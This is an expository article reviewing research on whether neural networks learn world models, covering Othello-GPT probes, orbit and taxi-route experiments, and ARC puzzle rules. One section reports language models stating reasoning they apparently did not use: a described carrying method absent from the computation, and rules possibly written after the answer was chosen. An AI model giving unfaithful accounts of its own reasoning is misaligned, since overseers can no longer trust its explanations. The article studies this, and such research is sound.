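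They ran this test on a line with five positions. A transformer trained on legal walks had a rescaled R-IB of 0.48 and a D-IB of 0.68. An LSTM, an older design that updates a running summary after every step, did better, with 0.78 and 0.92, although both models had learned to predict a legal next step every time.

An orbit's state consists of continuous quantities (masses, relative positions and relative velocities), so two inputs rarely have exactly the same state. The researchers used 100 datasets whose answers were simple functions of the state, and measured how close the network's predictions for two inputs were. They compared this with the same measurement for a method that used the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

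### Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks on Othello, a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. On each move, a player places a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a line between two of their own, and the discs in between change colour. The networks learned from 20 million games, each written as a list of squares, with no picture of the board. Their top prediction for the next move was legal 99.2% to 99.9% of the time according to a table in the paper, although the text gives about 90%.

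The transformer's rescaled scores on the inductive bias probe were 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB. The same design with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning the game therefore did not make the transformer better at treating identical boards alike, and it made the transformer more likely to treat different boards alike.

The researchers suggest that the transformer treats boards with the same legal moves alike. It was trained only to predict the next move, so training did little to make it distinguish such boards. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. The four other network designs showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the predicted board was often wrong but had the right legal moves.

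But the transformer could reuse some of what it had learned. When the researchers fine-tuned it to decide whether black or white had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a transformer with no training on Othello. Training on the game also helped with two other questions about the board.

The coin-toss labels may explain part of this difference. Under them, two boards that differ by a single disc are no more likely to share a label than any other two boards, but for most real questions such boards have similar answers. A network that represents the board square by square would probably treat them alike, which would lower its D-IB. The test also used only different orders of the same ten opening moves, so it covers a small part of the game.

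### Reading and editing the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) had earlier found a representation of the board inside a network trained on Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, they trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They then removed every game that began with one of the four possible first moves, about a quarter of all possible games, and trained another network on the rest. It made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on test games it could not have memorised.

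They looked for the board in the network's internal activity by training probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Probes that were small neural networks misclassified only 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when the same kind of probe was used on an untrained network. Linear probes, which can only compute weighted sums of the activity, misclassified at least 20%.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this information by editing the activity until the probe reported a different colour for one square, then checking whether the network's predictions fitted the altered board. They counted both missed legal moves and included illegal moves as errors. The edited network made 0.12 errors per position on average, while predictions that ignored the edit would have had 2.68. The edits worked even for boards that can't occur in a legal game, with 0.06 errors compared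 with 2.59. Training could not have included such boards, so a memorised list of positions and moves can't explain this result.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that the linear probes had failed because they classified discs by colour. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, so a black disc changes category at every turn. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate. The researchers could also change the network's predictions by adding the direction for "mine" to its activity, which worked about as well as the more complicated edits.

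*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes can find the Othello board even in a single-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) tests seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and finds further evidence that they learn the board.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network updates its representation of the board and then uses it to work out the legal moves. This account is incomplete, because Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the network often works out the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still changed the predictions at that stage, so the network probably uses both methods.

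These findings are compatible with weak scores on the inductive bias probe. The edits show that the network uses a board to predict moves, while the probe tests whether a network relies on the board when it learns something new from 100 examples. A network could use the board to predict moves but not to learn something new. The experiments also used different networks, which could explain some of the disagreement.

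### Taxi routes and detours

Before the orbit experiment, some of the same researchers had studied the question with maps. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan. Each route gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "north" or "southwest". Some networks learned from the shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, and others from random walks through the streets.

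Nearly 100% of the turns these networks predicted were legal, and the network trained on shortest routes usually found the shortest route between new pairs of places. But predicting legal moves can be a very weak test. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows and seven columns, played until the board is full, a program that picks a column at random, with no knowledge of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of possible positions.

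A better test compares two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. The network should accept the same continuations after both, as anyone with a map would. A perfect map would score 1. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50.

The researchers also introduced detours by replacing some of a network's turns with other legal turns chosen at random. The table gives the share of routes that stayed on real streets and reached the destination.

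| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A driver who knew the streets could handle any of these detours. The training data for the network trained on shortest routes rarely included recoveries from wrong turns, so the network could predict those routes without learning the streets off them. The result was similar in Othello, where a network trained on random games handled forced moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

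Vafa and colleagues also drew a street map from the random-walk network's routes. It contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's map was incoherent, rather than a good map with occasional errors.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, dispute this after examining that network's internal activity. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from the activity when the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited the activity to move the taxi's represented position next to its destination. For 94.0% of the intersections they could test, the network made the correct final turn from the new position in more than half of the trials. Other probes correctly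 identified the next intersection for 89.2% of legal turns, so the network also represents how the streets connect.

Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to the network misidentifying the current intersection. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its internal activity, so the representations overlap. On a long ride with the destination still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for a wrong one can become stronger. Such situations almost never occurred in training. The resulting errors depend on the ride, which may be why they distort a reconstructed map more than random errors do.

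Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on a severe detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%. Losing track of the position therefore explains part of the problem, but more than a quarter of the rides in the detour test still failed.

Their defence applies only to the networks trained on random walks. In the network trained on shortest routes, only 12.7% of intersections met the 90% standard, so the original criticism still seems right there. That network's training routes also resembled ordinary taxi rides more than random walks do.

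Beckmann and colleagues found that intersections with the same legal turns have similar representations, much like the merged Othello boards. In the random-walk network, however, the representations were still distinct enough to tell the intersections apart. When the network confused two similar intersections, its next turn was often legal anyway. A network that tends to group states by their legal moves may therefore still have a more detailed model.

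### Ellipses or forces

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied with *From Kepler to Newton*, in which they argued that the original transformer failed because of how its designers had set it up, and that small changes can make a transformer represent forces.

The first problem Liu and colleagues identify is how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, like a word. The symbols started with random representations, so the network had to learn from the data that interval 3,500 is next to interval 3,501. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read the coordinates from the trained network's representations of these symbols, the R² was only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit turned into four fuzzy clusters. Without accurate coordinates, the network can't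 work out a planet's distance from the sun, which it needs to calculate the force on the planet.

In smaller experiments with waves in one dimension, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of intervals, V, and the number of training symbols, D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

By this formula, doubling the number of intervals requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

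Vafa and colleagues had tried giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of symbols, but found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that when a network uses its own predictions to make later ones, small errors build up and can send a predicted planet into the sun or off to infinity. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than symbols at every training set size they tried.

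Even then, the network did not represent forces precisely. The remaining change was to limit its context, the number of past positions it can use. Newton's law makes this possible because, for a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + (Δt)² × acceleration,

and the acceleration depends only on the current position and the sun's mass. Suppose a planet circles the sun at distance 1 with speed 1, and Δt is 0.2. If it was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull changes the first coordinate by −0.04, which gives (0.980, 0.199), almost exactly the right answer. A network that receives only two positions therefore has good reason to calculate the pull. With 100 positions, it can instead work out the ellipse and continue along it.

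Liu and colleagues trained networks with both contexts and used linear probes to look for forces and for the measurements of the ellipse.

| Past positions available | R² for the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

They call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network predicted future positions more accurately, which they attribute to its lower sensitivity to noise. A developer who chose the network with the better predictions would therefore pick the one that represents forces less well. The network with 100 positions could have learned to use only the last two, but it did not.

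Any planet that orbits a star alone follows an ellipse, so the ellipse isn't a spurious cue like the grass behind a cow. But it is a narrower regularity than Newton's law, and it no longer holds when a second large planet pulls the first off its path.

### What remains in dispute

The reply shows that a transformer can avoid the original failure. It also gives a plausible explanation for the failure, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The probe examined only the representations of the input symbols, and later layers might have combined them into a better map. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store the map in a nonlinear form. Linear probes also seemed to show that Othello-GPT had no simple representation of the board, until Nanda and colleagues looked for "mine" and "yours".

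Their setting was also much simpler than the original. Each simulation had one planet and one time step, and the sun's mass never changed, so the strength of the pull depended only on distance. In the original experiment, the masses also varied. They chose to allow two past positions because they knew that two are enough under Newton's law. A scientist studying an unknown system might not know how many to allow.

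More basically, the two teams tested for different things. Liu and colleagues showed that forces can be read from the network's activity, but they didn't edit those forces to check whether the network uses them, as Li and colleagues had done with Othello boards. They also didn't fine-tune the network on new tasks, which was the original test. They speculate that a network with a Newtonian model would perform better in unfamiliar situations, but they didn't test this.

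Running the inductive bias probe on both their networks would be a fairer comparison. If the Newtonian network learned to predict forces from fewer examples than the Keplerian one, and could adapt to a sun with a different mass, that would be good evidence that it can reuse what it learned. If the two did equally well, the high R² for forces would be little evidence of what the network can do beyond predicting orbits.

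## Grid puzzles solved by intended and unintended rules

Liu and colleagues had to search a network's internal activity to find out whether it represented ellipses or forces. Reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering, can write a rule in plain English. Researchers can then compare the rule with the answer, but they also have to ask whether the model used the rule it wrote.

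Several groups have done this with puzzles in the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted the puzzles to require only knowledge that people are born with or acquire very early, such as knowing that a scene consists of objects and that one shape can contain another.

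A solver can get one ARC puzzle about counting right without being able to count in general. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, therefore wrote ten easy puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each puzzle has three test grids, for 480 in total. With three guesses per grid, people solved about 91% of the grids and GPT-4, then the leading language model, solved about 19%.

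### Two rules that fit one puzzle

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the input is a row of coloured cells and the answer is the colour in the middle. Models usually receive the colours as arbitrary numbers, with 1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green and so on. A solver can still find patterns in these numbers, as in this invented version of the puzzle.

| | Row | Number codes | Colour in the middle | Colour with the second-smallest number |
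|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | blue, yellow, orange | 1, 4, 7 | yellow | yellow |
| Demonstration | cyan, green, red | 8, 3, 2 | green | green |
| Test | magenta, brown, blue | 6, 9, 1 | brown | magenta |

The position rule and the number rule both fit the demonstrations and give different answers only on the test grid. When Claude Sonnet 4 received the real puzzle as numbers, it proposed finding the values that appear least often, sorting them and returning the second smallest. If every colour appears once, this procedure is the same as the number rule in the table. On the real test grid, the procedure happened to give the right answer.

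Coincidences like this are likely when there are few demonstrations. In a row of three different colours chosen at random, the middle cell has the middle number a third of the time, so the number rule fits two such rows with probability 1/9. If a solver tries 50 irrelevant rules with the same odds, five or six of them will fit both demonstrations on average. A third demonstration would reduce that to about two. The 1,000 coin-toss features seemed to identify cows for the same reason.

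### The rules that models and people gave

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) asked three reasoning models for both a rule and an output grid. When the puzzles were given as numbers, OpenAI's o3 got 77.1% of the 480 grids right on its only attempt. People got 73.0% right on their first attempt, but they saw pictures. When o3 was given pictures instead of numbers, it got 5.6% right, or 29.2% if it could write and run Python programs.

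The researchers then sorted the rules by hand. They called a rule intended if it captured the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, unintended if it fitted the demonstrations in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them. The table gives each category's share of the right answers for models that received numbers and could use Python. In this condition, o3 scored 75.6%.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Missing or unclear |
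|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's right answers therefore came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because so many explanations were unclear. It would be 9% if the unclear ones were excluded, and 26% in the unlikely case that all of them were based on an unintended or incorrect rule. The comparison is also confounded by input format, since people saw colours and the models saw numbers. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people given numbers might have used some of the same shortcuts.

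Some unintended rules relied on the order of the numbers that represent colours. In a puzzle about "above and below", o3 told cells apart by which colour had the larger number, because the out-of-place colour happened to have the larger number in both demonstrations. Other rules relied on a visual feature that often accompanies the concept. To find the shape at the bottom of a stack, Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest fraction of the rectangle around it. Lower shapes often have cells hidden by other shapes, so the rule often works, but it fails when the shape on top is sparser.

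The published percentages imply that o3's grid was right in about 264 of 275 cases (96%) when it gave an intended rule, and in about 76 of 137 (55%) when it gave an unintended one. For Gemini the figures are 95% and 54%. So unintended rules that fitted every demonstration still failed on the next grid nearly half the time. Part of the difference may be because models give unintended rules more often on hard puzzles, where they would have made more mistakes anyway.

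### Whether the stated rule is the one the model used

Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by the school method of carrying the 1, but Lindsey and colleagues found no trace of that method in its computation. A reasoning model might likewise solve a puzzle with one method and describe a different one.

Beger and colleagues checked whether each output grid matched the model's stated rule. It did in more than 90% of cases for every model, whether the grids were given as pictures or numbers, and in 98% for o3 with numbers. This check is weak for correct answers, because if the position rule and the number rule both give yellow, a yellow answer matches either rule.

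Wrong answers are more informative than correct ones. One puzzle requires the solver to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This rule fits the demonstrations but gives the wrong grid on the test. If Gemini had used the intended rule and only described it badly, its grid should have been right. But a model could also choose a grid first and then write a rule to match it, and comparing the rule with the grid can't exclude that.

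The rules also varied between attempts. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 test cases, the rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases, although overall accuracy stayed about the same. If o3 solves a puzzle by colour number in one attempt, it may therefore use a different rule in the next.

Classifying the rules takes human judgement. Four people who independently sorted 192 rules agreed on 84.8% of them on average, which is a decent rate, but the disagreements are not small compared with an unintended share of about 20%. Some cases are debatable in principle. For a puzzle about "inside and outside", Gemini proposed deleting every magenta cell that touches a black region connected to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues list this rule as unintended because it replaces containment with local connections, but being outside means something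 close to having an open path to the edge. The rule would wrongly remove only the outer layer of a thick magenta object, but it is much closer to the intended idea than sorting colours by number.

### When the rule is better than the grid

Beger and colleagues borrow cognitive science's distinction between performance, how well someone does on a test, and competence, the ability the test is supposed to measure. When the grids were presented as numbers, o3 got 75.6% of them right but gave an intended rule in only about 57% of all cases, so its score overstated how often it found the intended rule.

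When the models worked from pictures and could use Python, accuracy understated how often they found the intended rule instead of overstating it. o3 gave the intended rule in 40.0% of cases but got only 29.2% of the grids right. The difference was larger for Gemini, at 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misread the size of a grid or put an object one cell away from where it belonged, and a grid with a single wrong cell counts as wrong. When o3 had to work from pictures, its accuracy fell by 46 percentage points but its share of intended rules fell by only about 17, so accuracy alone exaggerates how much ability it lost.

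Even the number-based scores partly reflect formatting. Without tools, Claude's accuracy rises from 60.2% to 72.5% if grids with extra brackets or unusual separators count as correct, while o3's doesn't change.

### Ten tests for every puzzle

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so recent models may have trained on it. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles from three parts: a layout, a selector that picks out certain objects, and an action. For example, the layout might be a hollow yellow rectangle with red cells around and inside it, the selector "inside the rectangle", and the action "turn green". Combining the same action with a different selector, such as "above the reference object", produces a puzzle about a different concept.

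They used it to make ConceptARC-100, which has 100 puzzles for each of the 16 concepts, with three demonstrations and ten test grids per puzzle. Reviewers checked all 1,600 puzzles by hand. The researchers tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the results don't show how the leading commercial models would do. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the test grids right. It got at least one test grid right in 93.2% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23.2%.

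Qwen must apply a reliable rule to some puzzles and a partial or unstable one to many others, because the share of puzzles on which it gets all ten grids right falls between two extremes. If it solved either all of a puzzle's grids or none, that share would be about 63%. If each grid had an independent 63.5% chance of success, the share would be about 1% (0.635¹⁰). Qwen also answers each test grid in a separate run, so it has to infer the rule ten times. Some of its failures may therefore come from applying different rules on different runs, as the models in Beger and colleagues' study often did.

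Too few demonstrations may also be part of the problem. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small image network, VARC, on the demonstrations alone. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it got 17.6% of the test grids right. With 24, it got 77.4% right. It also solved all ten grids for 58.3% of the puzzles, a higher share than any of the language models achieved with three demonstrations. Extra demonstrations rule out accidental patterns, but they also give a network more training in producing the right output.

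The researchers also examined Qwen's internal activity just after it had read the three demonstrations. They compared each puzzle with one that shared its action and one that didn't, and measured how often the activity was closer to that of the puzzle with the same action. Chance would be 50%. The rate was 73.4% at the best layer, and 71.6% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. A simple list of visual features reached about 60% under the same restriction. Qwen's activity tends to be similar, for instance, across puzzles that move objects, even when they belong to different concepts.

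Qwen can represent the action and still get the puzzle wrong, because a complete rule also has to state which objects to act on (the selector). In the yellow rectangle example, a model might recognise that something turns green but pick the small cells instead of the ones inside. The measurements are consistent with this, since activity at the same layer grouped puzzles by selector only 57.7% of the time. But Qwen did slightly better on concepts that depend mainly on selection (66.0%) than on those that depend mainly on the action (60.9%), so poor selection can't fully explain its errors.

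Mondorf and colleagues also note that their evidence is only correlational, because they did not edit the activity to see whether the model's answers changed. The grouping by action may therefore be a by-product that Qwen hardly uses.

### Scores of newer models

The models that Beger and colleagues tested are now far behind the best ones. At least two people without special training solved each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the foundation that runs these benchmarks. At the end of the 2025 competition, ARC Prize put the best verified commercial model at 37.6%. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

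The scores in ARC Prize reports are only for puzzles that ARC Prize keeps wholly or partly private, so models are unlikely to have got them by recalling answers. But the scores count correct grids, whether or not the model used the intended rule, and private puzzles can use the same number codes as public ones.

A small experiment by Beger and colleagues suggests that a model's accuracy depends on which symbols encode the colours. They replaced each digit with another symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "&" for 2, and gave the public puzzles to GPT-5.2. Its average accuracy over two runs fell from 79.0% to 65.2% on the original ARC and from 23.0% to 15.1% on ARC-AGI-2. They infer that the model has overfitted to the digits. It might have used patterns in the numbers, remembered published puzzles in their usual form, or had trouble reading grids of punctuation. Keeping the digits but randomly changing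 which colour each one represents would help to separate these explanations, because a model that uses the intended rule should give the same answer every time once its digits are converted back to colours.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the pairs of grids with small games that have no instructions. Players have to find out what their actions do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the scoring. Each level is worth

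(human actions / model actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1, where the human is the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs 20 actions where the human needed 10 gets 25% for the level, so the score is not the share of games it completes. In March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 62.7% on the benchmark's partly private games when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. The two runs used different reasoning settings, but with the same setting the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%.

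Memory had made a similar difference to the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's official test, which discarded its reasoning after each action, and 38.3% in OpenAI's own test, which kept it. Like the misread pictures, the official test probably understated the model's ability to work out rules. Chollet accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer, but not software built for the benchmark. The distinction is reasonable, since with hand-made software Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the software's developers knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

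Scores on new games can also overstate what a model has learned. Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was much smaller on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It wrote out the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, although the Witness results can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

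### Altered word problems and open conjectures

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) made similar changes to school math word problems, replacing the names and numbers and sometimes adding an irrelevant clause. Models became less accurate after these changes, especially when a clause was added. Suppose Anna picks 12 apples and 9 pears, and 3 of the pears are smaller than usual. A model that subtracts the 3 when it counts the fruit is following a rule of using every number in the problem.

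That result is dated, because much stronger models have replaced the ones in the study. GPT-5.2's lower scores with symbols suggest that surface changes to a problem can still affect newer models, but those scores were on grid puzzles, so they don't show how current models handle the problem about Anna's pears.

Unsolved problems provide a different kind of evidence, since a model can't recall a published answer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) claims that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines. If the proof is correct, it is strong evidence that the model can extend mathematical reasoning beyond known answers, because a single false step makes a proof fail, however plausible the rest looks. But this is one success that OpenAI chose to mention, so it is little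 help in judging how often the model succeeds or whether an irrelevant detail could mislead it on an easier problem.

### Whether an unintended rule is a fault

Two or three demonstrations never determine a single rule, so any rule that fits them and gives the right answer is arguably acceptable. Beger and colleagues don't call unintended rules incorrect, and they agree that unfamiliar reasoning can be useful, for example to find new patterns in protein sequences. ARC Prize's tests of Astra also measure results and the number of actions, not how humanlike the reasoning is. ARC Prize highlights Astra's ability to turn unfamiliar games into compact logical rules in its own shorthand. Few people would play a game that way, but the shorthand helped the model keep track of the game and plan its moves.

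The opposing argument is that a model's score is poor evidence that it has ideas such as objects and containment if it gets the right grid by sorting colour numbers. Chollet designed ARC to measure a humanlike form of general intelligence, and he assumed that solvers would prefer simple combinations of such ideas. Beger and colleagues add that models need to grasp the abstractions people use if they are to generalise as people expect and explain themselves in terms people understand.

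These positions conflict less when applied to particular rules. Sorting by colour number is empirically spurious because it fits the demonstrations by chance and fails when the grid is recoloured. One can object to it without caring whether models think like people. Checking for an open path to the edge is unusual but nearly equivalent to the intended rule, so the objection is mostly that a person would have stated the rule differently. o3's 55% success rate with unintended rules suggests that many of them are also spurious, but researchers would have to test each rule on new grids to find out which.

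Even a model that finds the intended rule may not be able to use it in other ways. Beger, Yi and Mitchell built the benchmark *PotARCin* (2026) to test this ability in models that can solve an ARC puzzle. According to a summary by Mondorf and colleagues, models could state a rule correctly as a formal procedure and still give inconsistent answers when they had to recognise examples of it, produce new ones or work backwards from an output to an input.
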